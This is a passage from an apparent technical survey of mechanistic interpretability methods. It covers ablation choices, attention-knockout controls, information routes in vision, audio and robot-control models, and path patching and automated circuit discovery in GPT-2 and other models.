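Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction for prompt $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ always outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No other method whose replacements are independent of the prompt can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any extra damage such a method does must therefore come from spoofing.

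On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11 percent as much damage as zeroing, 33 percent as much as averaging and 18 percent as much as using a random prompt. Nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing that component thus came from the choice of zero, not from the loss of information. The ranking of components from optimal ablation also had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.59 for zeroing.

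The constant has to be fitted for every component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the average output and trains for up to 1,000 steps with 20 examples each, checking every 50 steps and stopping after 150 without improvement. This is feasible for a few hundred heads but takes a lot of compute for thousands of edges. For an attention edge, one could fit a constant to replace the value that one position reads from another, but Li and Janson tested only components and the connections between them, not attention edges between tokens.

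Optimal ablation also removes only information that varies across the prompts. If every prompt asks who owns a company, the fitted constant can still convey that the question is about ownership. The ownership relation would then look unimportant, even if the model could not answer without it. Replacing activations with their average over the same prompts has the same weakness, so the prompts need to vary in the information being traced.

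Content from a matched prompt is usually the best replacement when a suitable pair exists, partly because it tends to produce more familiar activations, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. But it can insert a wrong answer as well as remove the right one. Suppose information about Beats Music raises the logit of "Apple" by 2, and the replacement raises "Google" by 2 instead. The logit difference between "Apple" and "Google" then falls by 4, but only 2 of that comes from losing the original information. Checking the two logits separately distinguishes the two effects.

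Replacing only part of the information about a token can cause further damage. Zhu and colleagues tested four models on maths problems with keyboard errors in 10 percent of the words, then restored the attention scores from the correct text, the embeddings of the correct words, or both. In Llama-3.1-8B, the errors lowered accuracy by 34 points. Restoring attention alone lowered it by about 14 more, while restoring the embeddings recovered about 19 points and restoring both recovered about 24. Restoring attention alone significantly lowered accuracy in three of the four models. These tests used only 100 problems per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest it is better to replace a source's key and value together unless the aim is to separate their effects.

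### General damage and control edges

Even with a good replacement, blocking hundreds of edges might hurt any prediction, regardless of which edges are blocked. One can test for this by blocking the same number of control edges into the same reading position in the same layers. As a control, Abhinandan and colleagues used random text of the same length, and accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points. The 5.6-point drop from blocking the question is therefore unlikely to result from the number of edges alone.

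Blocking the same number of tokens can still disturb a head's output by different amounts. If a head gives 60 percent of its attention to the subject and 2 percent to the control tokens, blocking the controls barely changes its output. A stricter control also matches the amount of attention removed or the size of the change in the head's output, and excludes any attention sink. Gong and colleagues used a similar control for removing heads, searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output distribution. When they removed these sets, their method ranked the known backup heads no better than chance, so its success depended on which heads they removed.

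Strict matching takes many runs, and there may be no other edges as strong as the strongest ones to compare them with. When matching is impractical, one can at least check whether the same block leaves intact a different prediction that does not rely on the source in question. If it damages both predictions equally, the drop provides little evidence about the information under study.

### What a drop or a flat result establishes

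A large drop that survives these controls shows that the blocked edges are needed on the prompts tested, given the rest of the model as it is. Heimersheim and Nanda call such edges "necessary to maintain" the behavior. This finding does not extend to prompts that express the same fact differently, or to a later version of the model with a stronger backup route. If the block covered nine layers, the finding applies to the edges as a group, not to each one. It also does not show that these edges could produce the answer alone. Determining whether an entire set of routes is necessary requires a separate test of the whole circuit.

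If blocking edges causes no drop, the model can maintain the prediction without them, at least by the measure used, but it may still use them when nothing is blocked.

| Fault | Mechanism | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False negatives** | | | |
| Relay token | Information reaches the last position through another token | The answer depends on the source, but blocking the direct edge changes little | Also block the relay from reading the source |
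| Duplicate route | Another head or layer carries the same information | The joint drop exceeds the sum of separate drops | Block all candidates, then reopen one at a time |
| Self-repair | Later components or normalization offset the loss | Large direct effect, small total effect | Freeze later components, or remove suspected backups too |
| **False positives** | | | |
| Attention sink | Attention moves from the sink to tokens the head normally ignores | The drop occurs whatever token stands there | Spare the sink, after measuring where it is |
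| Unfamiliar activations | The replacement misleads later layers | The effect changes greatly with the replacement value | Use matched prompts or optimal ablation |
| General damage | The block disrupts processing unrelated to the source | Control edges or unrelated predictions suffer equally | Match controls by number, layer and size of disturbance |

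## Routes from images, sound and instructions to the answer

A model that answers questions about a picture usually converts it into vectors called image tokens and places them in the same sequence as the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, uses 576 of them. The transformer processes image tokens and words in the same way, so researchers can block attention between them just as they do in text. Choosing which tokens to block is easier than in a text prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", where researchers have to decide which words express the relation. Image, sound and text tokens occupy separate positions, so one block can remove everything that one kind of input passes to another. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) extended attention knockout to such models and measured what each kind of input contributes to the last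 position and what passes between the kinds.

### Direct and mediated routes

Most of these studies test two hypotheses. On the direct route, the last token reads the image tokens itself. On the mediated route, the question words read the image first and the last token reads the question words, which act as relay tokens. Two blocks, applied separately and together in all layers, can tell the routes apart:

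| Block | Only the direct route works | Only the mediated route works | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token from reading the image | Drop | No drop | No drop |
| Question words from reading the image | No drop | Drop | No drop |
| Both | Drop | Drop | Drop |

Some studies also stop the last token from reading the question words, but this removes the question itself as well.

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) combined single blocks with patching in Qwen3-VL-4B. Each pair of prompts had the same question but different pictures, which called for different answers. They ran the model on the first picture but, in every layer, replaced the question words' vectors with those from a run on the second. The last token could then get information about the first picture from the image tokens and about the second from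 the question words. The table shows which picture the answer matched when the pictures were photographs, and by how many percentage points each block lowered or raised accuracy.

| Task | Answers matching the question words | Last token cut off from image | Question words cut off from image | Last token cut off from question words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
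| Locate one object relative to another | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Locate an object in the picture | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

For the two location tasks, patching and blocking both suggest that the model uses the mediated route. For naming objects, patching suggests the direct route, yet blocking that route does not hurt performance. Salazar and colleagues explain that the model can fall back on the mediated route. When they replaced the photograph with random noise and inserted the question words' vectors from the original run, the model still named 81.9 percent of the objects correctly. Those vectors therefore contain the object's identity, even though the model normally takes it directly from the image.

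This may also explain why two earlier knockout studies disagreed. Clement Neo and colleagues concluded that object information goes directly to the last token, while *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* found mediation in every task. The results could differ if a fallback works in one setting but not in the other.

The route also depends on the input. With simple coloured shapes instead of photographs, the model located a single object by the direct route in every case. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming towards the mediated route, but rewording the question did not change the dominant route in any task. The main patching results also held in LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and larger Qwen3-VL models.

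The route that the study calls direct may not always be direct. Salazar and colleagues never patched or blocked the special tokens that mark the turns of the conversation. The ones after the question could take in information from the image and pass the answer on to the last token, which would also explain why cutting the last token off from the question words had so little effect.

### Distraction by irrelevant images

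Adding irrelevant images to a question makes models answer less accurately. *Back to the Question* measured this on 9,052 multiple-choice questions and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Five irrelevant images lowered average accuracy by 13.3 points, while five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2 points. Most of the harm therefore comes from what the images show rather than from the longer input. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B which image to use recovered only 18 percent of the accuracy it had lost.

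The blocks covered layers 9 to 17 of that model's 28. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it in every rotation of the options. By this standard, distractors had made 2,323 correct answers incorrect, while another 4,118 stayed correct.

| Block | Broken answers repaired | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| All other positions from reading the distractors | 56% | 5% |
| Text tokens from reading the distractors | 47% | 5% |
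| Answer position from reading the distractors | 3% | 2% |
| Image tokens from reading anything before their own image | 10% | 57% |

Blocking attention from the text to the distractors corrected about 1,090 wrong answers and made about 210 correct answers wrong. Blocking it in all 28 layers corrected 57 percent, so the middle layers account for most of the effect. On individual benchmarks, blocking it only in layers 0 to 8 corrected 8 to 33 percent, and blocking it only in layers 18 to 27 corrected 5 to 13 percent.

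The answer position may still receive the distractors' content through the text. The damage in the last row is ambiguous because that mask may have cut off the image tokens from an attention sink at the start of the prompt.

### How long a model needs the image

A model that reasons before answering may need the image again while it writes. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested this in Qwen2.5-VL-32B by blocking either the question or the generated answer from reading the image. When the model gave only a final count, blocking the answer tokens caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but blocking the question in early and middle layers did. When the model reasoned step by step, blocking the answer tokens also lowered accuracy. This held for both drawn shapes and photographs, although reasoning did not improve accuracy on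 the photographs. When the model was instructed to reason but had to answer immediately, blocking the answer tokens no longer lowered accuracy, so the instruction alone was not enough to cause the dependence.

The image seems to matter during the answer only when the text lacks the necessary facts. In one task, the model first found the quadrant with a particular object and then counted the objects of a given colour there. A written list of all the objects and their colours made the image unnecessary during the answer, but the same list without colours did not.

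Osaka and colleagues then timed the block according to what the model had written. Blocking the image just before the model named the first relevant colour reduced accuracy, but blocking it after the model had written enough colours to answer did not. At the same two points, they replaced the image's stored keys and values with those of a recoloured picture that had a different correct count. The early replacement shifted answers towards the new count, and the late one did not. This is better evidence than the block alone, because disruption by itself would not favour a particular wrong number.

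The model's own words can thus act as relay tokens, but how much the model still depends on the image after the same words can also vary with what earlier positions had read. Osaka and colleagues replayed the same first 64 tokens of an answer and blocked the image from token 65 onward. The block lowered the score by 6 points if the question had been able to read the image during the replay, and by 14 if it had not. When the opening text came from a run in which the question could not read the image, the losses were 16 and 36 points respectively.

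The tests timed by the words the model wrote used only drawn shapes and one model. They also do not show whether writing the colours made the image unnecessary or the model had already determined its answer by then. InternVL3-14B showed several of the other patterns, but less consistently.

### Audio models and the task

*Direct or Mediated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to four audio models, blocking five layers at a time. In speech recognition, stopping the generated words from reading the audio generally did the most damage, though one model, Step-Audio-R1, also relied heavily on the prompt. In multiple-choice questions about sounds, the models depended more on the prompt reading the audio, which tended to happen in earlier layers, and on the answer reading the prompt, often in later layers.

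The two tasks also differ in output length. A multiple-choice answer needs only one choice, while a transcript needs new details from the recording for every word, and a short instruction would have to hold all of them if the information passed through it. The contrast resembles the one between immediate answers and reasoning in Osaka and colleagues' study, so it may depend more on how much the model has to write than on speech recognition itself.

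Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why the models cope badly with two recordings joined together. In Audio-Flamingo-Next, the word error rate rose only from 1.7 to 1.9 percent, but accuracy on spoken commands fell from 97 percent for single clips to 44 percent for questions about both clips. The questions about both clips were also harder, since some asked about order or position. Simple classifiers applied to the prompt tokens could still identify what each clip contained, with a best accuracy of 67 to 90 percent depending on the model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models fail to retrieve this information when answering. The knockouts can't confirm this, because they used ordinary recordings that the models mostly handled well.

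### Robot-control models

A robot-control model receives camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked attention in two such models, either while the models processed the input or while they generated actions. The table gives success rates in percent over 200 simulated episodes per task set, with attention blocked in all layers.

| Model and block | Long tasks | Goals | Spatial relations | Objects |
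|---|---|---|---|---|
| **π0.5**, no block | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Image and text from reading each other | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Actions from reading text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Actions from reading images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **OpenVLA**, no block | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Image access while processing the input | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Actions from reading text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
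| Actions from reading images | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 acts mainly on information from the images, while OpenVLA needs both images and text. As a control, they blocked the actions' access to just a newline token in OpenVLA, which lowered the score by 0.4 points on average. Blocking access to the whole prompt lowered it by 70.5 points, so blocking as such does not explain the large drop.

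In π0.5, image and text tokens can attend to each other. On the goal tasks, the actions did not need to attend to the text directly, but success fell to 11.5 percent when the images and text could not exchange information beforehand. One explanation is that the image tokens take up the instruction and the actions get it from them. The results therefore do not show that π0.5 can do without the instruction.

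Two other results suggest caution in interpreting blocking experiments. Blocking all text lowered π0.5's success by about 14 points on average, but blocking only the words of the instruction lowered it by 1.3. Most of the loss must therefore involve the beginning-of-text token, which is probably an attention sink, and the newline token. On the long tasks, preventing image and text from attending to each other reduced success to zero, but also preventing the actions from attending to the text raised it to 71.5 percent. The first block probably left the text with unfamiliar vectors that disrupted the actions, so the zero does not measure how much the exchange between image and text normally contributes.

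### Two boundaries: repairing and blocking the image

If the text tokens have received the image information they need by a certain layer, changing the image tokens after that layer should have no effect. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) located this boundary in two ways. They used questions that a model answered correctly with a clear photograph but incorrectly with a blurred, noisy or dark version.

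The repair limit is measured by denoising, which means running the model on the damaged photograph and replacing all image tokens at one layer with their clean values. The limit is the depth at which this recovers fewer than half as many answers as it does at the language model's input. The blocking cutoff is measured on the clean photograph by preventing all text after the image from attending to it from a given layer to the end. The cutoff is the first starting layer at which half of the answers that depend on the image survive. Both values are interpolated between tested layers.

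| Model and benchmark | Layers | Repair limit | Blocking cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, MMBench | 32 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, MMBench | 28 | 14.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MMBench | 48 | 26.4 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, GQA | 48 | 22.4 | 22.6 |

Bhutani and colleagues decided in advance to count the boundaries as equivalent if the confidence interval for their difference stayed within two layers. Only LLaVA met this standard. The other comparisons were inconclusive, although Gemma showed a clear gap on MMBench for two of the three kinds of damage.

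The two boundaries can differ because blocking and repair test different things. Suppose a model reads the image in layers 20 and 26. If either reading is enough, blocking that starts after layer 20 does no harm, but a repair can still work until layer 26, provided the clean reading outweighs the damaged one. If the model needs both readings, blocking is harmless only after layer 26, and a repair has to come before layer 20. If the model reads the image in only one layer, the boundaries are the same.

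Gemma's gap on MMBench fits the first case. Bhutani and colleagues also restored the text tokens instead of the image tokens and found a range of layers where either repair worked. This range was 4.4 layers wide in Gemma, the widest of seven models, and 1.3 in LLaVA. But the gap could have other causes, because the two boundaries come from different photographs and blocking, unlike repair, redistributes attention.

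After the repair limit, simple classifiers could still read answer-related information from the image tokens, although changing it no longer affected the answer.

### Where information collects, and where studies disagree

Information often collects in tokens that come late in the prompt. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that, in videos with sound, visual and audio information moves into the question tokens and from there to the last token. When the prompt instead contained several candidate images or sounds, followed by the question and a reference item to match, the reference item collected information from the candidates and the question. A second route ran from the candidates through the letters of the answer options. These options compete, since blocking information flow from the wrong letters to the last token raised the probability of the right answer.

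Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the causal mask explains this, since later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. Abhinandan and colleagues' experiment on question order supports the idea, because the direct connection that mattered was always from whichever input came last.

The evidence conflicts on whether models still use images in late layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that discarding the video and audio tokens after layer 26 of 36 barely changed accuracy. Attention to the video rose in late layers, but they traced this rise to a few visual attention sinks. However, *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found that blocking the flow of information from the video to the generated captions, especially in deeper layers, improved the description of the sound when picture and sound did not match. Visual information apparently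 still influenced those captions late in the network.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues suspect that sinks also explain the captioning result. Sinks could explain high attention weights, but they do not easily explain why blocking the video improves what the model writes about the sound. The two tasks may need different routes, because a caption has to keep drawing new details from the clip, whereas a multiple-choice answer is one letter. Applying the same blocking to both tasks in one model would test this.

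Exact layer ranges are hard to compare across studies because the number of layers blocked at a time varies. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), which traces how instructions determine which of the conflicting inputs a model follows, blocks three, while Suharitdamrong and colleagues block seven. Much of the evidence also comes from Qwen models. *Back to the Question* ran its knockouts only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so information from distractors may take another route in the paper's other two models, even though distractors lowered their accuracy too.

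## Testing routes through several components

Suppose a head in layer 20 attends from "by" to "Beats Music", and blocking that attention edge lowers the probability of "Apple". The head may write a vector that directly raises the score of "Apple", or it may affect the answer only by changing where a head in layer 30 attends. Blocking the edge gives the same drop in both cases, because everything after the edge responds to the change.

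Path patching can tell these cases apart by testing the connections between components one at a time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about John and Mary.

### The four forward passes

The experimenter chooses one attention head as the sender and one or more receivers. Each receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream.

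1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the same outputs.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its corrupted output and freeze every other head at its clean output. Record the input that each receiver would now get.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the recorded inputs at the receivers. Let everything after them respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

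If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the logits can be computed directly from pass 3. The results of passes 1 and 2 can be reused for every sender, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes at most 288 more runs per prompt pair.

Three models can produce the same logit difference of 4 on the clean prompt through different routes. Suppose each has heads A, B and C in successive layers at the last position. A writes 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and C always adds 1 to the logit difference. In the first model, A's output counts directly towards the logit difference and B always adds 1. In the second, the final projection ignores A's output, but B reads it and adds that number plus 1. In the third, half of A's output counts directly, and B adds the other half plus 1.

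| Intervention | A acts directly | A acts through B | A does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace A's output everywhere | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch only A → final state | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Patch only A → B | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Ordinary activation patching, shown in the first row, cannot distinguish the models. When A acts through B, patching the edge from A to the final state changes nothing, because B stays frozen at its clean output of 3. Patching the edge from A to B makes B write 1 instead, which lowers the logit difference to 2.

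Here, a "direct" route from A to the output can pass through an MLP, because Wang and colleagues froze the other heads but let the MLPs recompute.

### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

The clean prompts were sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. Over more than 100,000 clean sentences, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time.

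Wang and colleagues searched backward from the output. They first used the final state at the last position as the receiver and found that only a few heads in the last layers had large effects. Patching three of these heads, called name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. Name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it. When they applied a name mover's value and output matrices to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Patching two other heads, called negative name movers, raised the logit difference. These heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its score.

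Wang and colleagues next asked how the name movers choose "Mary" over "John". The name movers' value matrices copy, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task, so they used the name movers' queries as receivers. They found four heads with a clear effect. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". They called these S-inhibition heads because the heads suppress attention to the subject.

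The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. To find out, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that changed one or both signals. Using random names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the positions of "Mary" and the first "John" lowered it to −0.99, so the position matters more. Reversing both signals lowered it to −3.16, which favors "John" almost as strongly as the original difference favored "Mary".

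But the S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", so an earlier component must already have brought the position of the first "John" there. Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed two kinds of heads at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to the word after it. By patching paths into the induction heads' keys, Wang and colleagues found that these heads depend on previous token heads.

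| Class | Heads | Where it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | From the word after the first "John" to "John" | Which name came before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 4 | From the last position to the second "John" | Which name and position to avoid |
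| Name mover | 3 | From the last position to "Mary" | The name "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From the last position to "Mary" | A lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | Mostly a name, when the name movers are missing |

The counts include three heads with less distinct attention patterns, which turned up when Wang and colleagues traced the S-inhibition heads' keys.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit of 26 heads by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 percent of the logit difference, which shows that it can do most of the task. Other tests are needed to check whether it contains every route the model uses.

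When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then repeated the path patching and found eight backup heads that had contributed little before. Four behaved much like name movers, but others copied both names equally or even favoured "John". Because of this self-repair, it makes sense to search again after removing the strongest heads.

The circuit suggests that if the model avoids names that occur twice, repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" in 23 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that one could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

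The account leaves out the MLPs. Removing a single MLP did little harm in most cases, but removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

### Giving every path its own input

Wang and colleagues tested one link at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of complete paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. To test the hypothesis that only certain paths matter, they give those paths the clean input and all the others a different input, then check whether the output stays the same.

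The difficulty is that paths share components. Take a network with two modules, $f_0$ and $f_1$, which each add their output to the stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The module $f_0$ feeds both $f_1$ and the output, so changing its input affects two paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every shared part until each path has its own input:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

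When all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ squares its input, the clean input is 1, and the replacement is 0. The clean output is $3^2 + 2 + 1 = 12$.

| Path with the replaced input | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Through $f_0$, then $f_1$ ($x_3$) | 4 | −8 |
| Through $f_1$ only ($x_2$) | 7 | −5 |
| Both of these | 3 | −9 |
| Through $f_0$ only ($x_1$) | 10 | −2 |

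Each change is exact, even though $f_1$ is nonlinear. But the two paths into $f_1$ have effects of −8 and −5 separately and only −9 together, so a hypothesis about several paths needs to be tested on all of them at once, not by adding up their separate effects.

The score for such a test is the proportion explained. If $L$ is the original model's loss on the actual next token, $L_H$ the loss when only the hypothesised paths keep the clean input, and $L_\varnothing$ the loss when none of the paths under study do, then

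$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|L_H - L|}{\mathbb{E}\,|L_\varnothing - L|}$$

A score of 1 means the patched model has the same loss as the original on every token. A score of 0 means the hypothesis does no better than assuming none of the studied paths matter, and the score can be negative. Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents improvements on some tokens from cancelling errors on others.

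### How much of induction the simple story explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this score to the standard account of induction heads. They tested a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs on ordinary web text. One head in the first layer attends to the previous token, and two in the second layer are induction heads. As a baseline, they replaced the input to every path through the two induction heads, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average.

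In the standard account of the "Harry Potter" example, the induction heads' value needs only the embedding of "Potter", their query only that of the second "Harry", and their key only what the previous token head supplies. These claims explained 64.1, 48.7 and 53.3 percent when tested separately, but only 28.2 percent when tested together. Each separate test restricts one input of the induction heads and leaves the other two intact. The joint test restricts all three, so a head must match a less informative query against less informative keys. Researchers who tested the claims only separately could easily have concluded that the standard account covers about half of what these heads do.

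Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked for missing paths. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they pass on a transformed copy of the token there. Letting the induction heads use these copies raised the value score to 86.2 percent and the query score to 72.6 percent. For the keys, they let all first-layer heads pass on the previous token but nothing earlier, which barely raised the score, to 55.8 percent. The joint score rose to 48.6 percent.

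The small gain for the keys suggested that earlier tokens matter after all. If the text contains "Mr Harry Potter" and later "Mr Harry", matching both words gives better evidence that "Potter" comes next than matching "Harry" alone. Letting the queries and keys use the last three tokens raised the joint score to 55.2 percent.

To find what was still missing, they looked at individual tokens on which the patched model did worse than the original. Many were words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the article. One of the two induction heads apparently also raises the score of words that tend to recur, whatever comes before them. To do this, its keys need information about which word is at each position. Adding the paths that carry this information brought the joint score to 73.5 percent.

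The standard account describes a real mechanism, but even in a two-layer model, the heads that carry it out do more than it describes. The remaining 26.5 percent is also a reason to be careful about naming heads after their most visible behaviour.

A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient on the tested text, but the model may also use others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of five identical components whose majority vote determines the output. Any three of them explain 100 percent of the behavior, although the model uses all five.

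### Automated circuit discovery

Researchers chose most of these paths by inspecting attention patterns. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with all component edges and tries to remove them one by one, working from the output back to the input:

```
H = all edges of the model
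for each component v, starting from the output:
    for each edge u -> v into v:
        H_new = H without u -> v
        if KL(model, H_new) - KL(model, H) < tau:
            H = H_new
return H
```

Once an edge is removed, it carries its value from the corrupted prompt. KL is the average divergence between the full model's predictions and the reduced model's. The threshold $\tau$ limits how much each removal can increase KL, but not the total increase. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. With a threshold of 0.01, a hundred removals that each add 0.009 would all be accepted, adding 0.9 in total.

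On the greater-than task ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. An earlier manual study had found all of them, and they covered all five types of component in that study's circuit. On the John and Mary task, ACDC did worse with the logit difference than with the KL divergence. It also tended to miss the negative name movers, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's score looks like an improvement. Even with the KL divergence, it kept them only at very small thresholds.

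#### Order and duplicate routes

Suppose two edges carry the same information, and the threshold is 0.05. Removing the first adds 0.01 to the divergence, so ACDC removes it. Removing the second would then add 0.60, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tested them in the opposite order, it would keep the first edge instead. Conmy and colleagues tested the edges into each component from later to earlier layers, and from higher- to lower-numbered heads. In one of their experiments, the order affected the results.

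*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search that goes through the circuit repeatedly until no single component can be removed. This catches components that become dispensable only after later removals, but the result can still depend on the order of removal. *LAWFUL* (2026) prunes in eight random orders and keeps the smallest circuit. That helps when looking for a compact circuit, but for finding every route it is better to compare the circuits from the different orders, since an edge that appears in only some of them may have a duplicate.

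#### Cost

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it examines, and each decision depends on the earlier ones. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) therefore expresses the computation ACDC needs as a sum over a sequence of interventions. The paper also tests a graph-learning method that avoids this sequence. When circuits could be no larger than the known circuit, ACDC and two gradient methods recovered more of the known circuit's edges than the graph-learning method did.

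Another way to save time is to make each run faster. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) stores numbers with 8 bits instead of 32, except for the attention head whose edge is being tested, which stays at full precision. Using 8 bits everywhere does not work, because rounding hides the small differences that ACDC has to measure. PAHQ reduced ACDC's running time by up to 80 percent and its memory use by up to 30 percent, but it did not reduce the number of runs.

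Gradient estimates can also provide a starting point for slower, more precise pruning methods. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) started one such method from EAP-IG edge scores and found a clear improvement on the MIB benchmark.

### Pruning heads before searching

In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of heads before the search begins. Their method, accelerated path patching, computes two importance scores that take little compute. One comes from an existing method for shrinking models and depends on a head's weights and typical activations. The other replaces the typical activations with the difference in activations between the clean and corrupted prompts, so it favours heads that respond to what the task changes. A head enters the search if either score selects it, because some heads matter for the task even though they behave the same on both prompts.

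This removed 56 percent of the heads on average, and the whole procedure took 60 to 93 percent less computation than automated path patching on all heads. Andersen and colleagues tested it on five tasks in four models. The table gives four of the 20 results, with the size of each circuit and the share of the logit difference it preserved.

| Model and task | Search over all heads | Search after pruning | Heads in common |
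|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 21 heads, 97% | 19 heads, 82% | 18 |
| GPT-2 large, John and Mary | 193 heads, 93% | 92 heads, 68% | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, greater-than | 34 heads, 79% | 62 heads, 79% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induction | 10 heads, 68% | 6 heads, 65% | 4 |

In GPT-2 large, the accelerated search missed more than half of the heads that the full search found, and its circuit lost a quarter of the performance. In Qwen2.5-7B, it matched the full search's performance on the greater-than task with a circuit made up mostly of different heads. Andersen and colleagues treat the full search as the ground truth, but the Qwen result suggests that neither circuit is the only one that works. The method is useful for finding a first circuit in a model that would otherwise be too large to search, but it is risky to conclude that a head doesn't matter because the circuit leaves it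 out.

### Isolating one path at a time

Patching an edge usually tests many paths at once, because everything after the receiver responds. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) developed a method called isolating path effects, described in *IPE*, which follows a change along one path only. For a path from $a$ through $b$ to $c$, with clean inputs $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ and a corrupted input $x_a'$, the change at each step is

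$$\Delta_a = f_a(x_a') - f_a(x_a), \quad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \quad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

We add the last change to the final state of the residual stream. In the example with doubling and squaring, the path through both modules gives $\Delta_0 = 0 - 2 = -2$ and $\Delta_1 = (3-2)^2 - 3^2 = -8$, the same as in the table. Only the components on the path have to run again.

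A model has far too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the output and extends a path backward only while its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never matters more than the part already found. That can fail if two earlier sources have large opposite effects on the same component. Their combined effect may then fall below the threshold, and the search stops before it reaches either source.

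On the John and Mary task, the method found 97.5 percent of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit and 47.6 percent of its edges. These figures do not count extra components, which a low threshold lets in. On MIB's measure of the distance between a circuit and the full model, where 0 is best, the version with corrupted prompts scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small. Patching edges one by one also scored 0.02, and random edges scored 0.75. The same version did worse on this task in Qwen2.5, scoring 0.57, compared with 0.72 for random edges and 0.01 for a gradient method. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in the deeper model. Lowering the threshold would find more, but the computation required grows exponentially.

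### Skill paths

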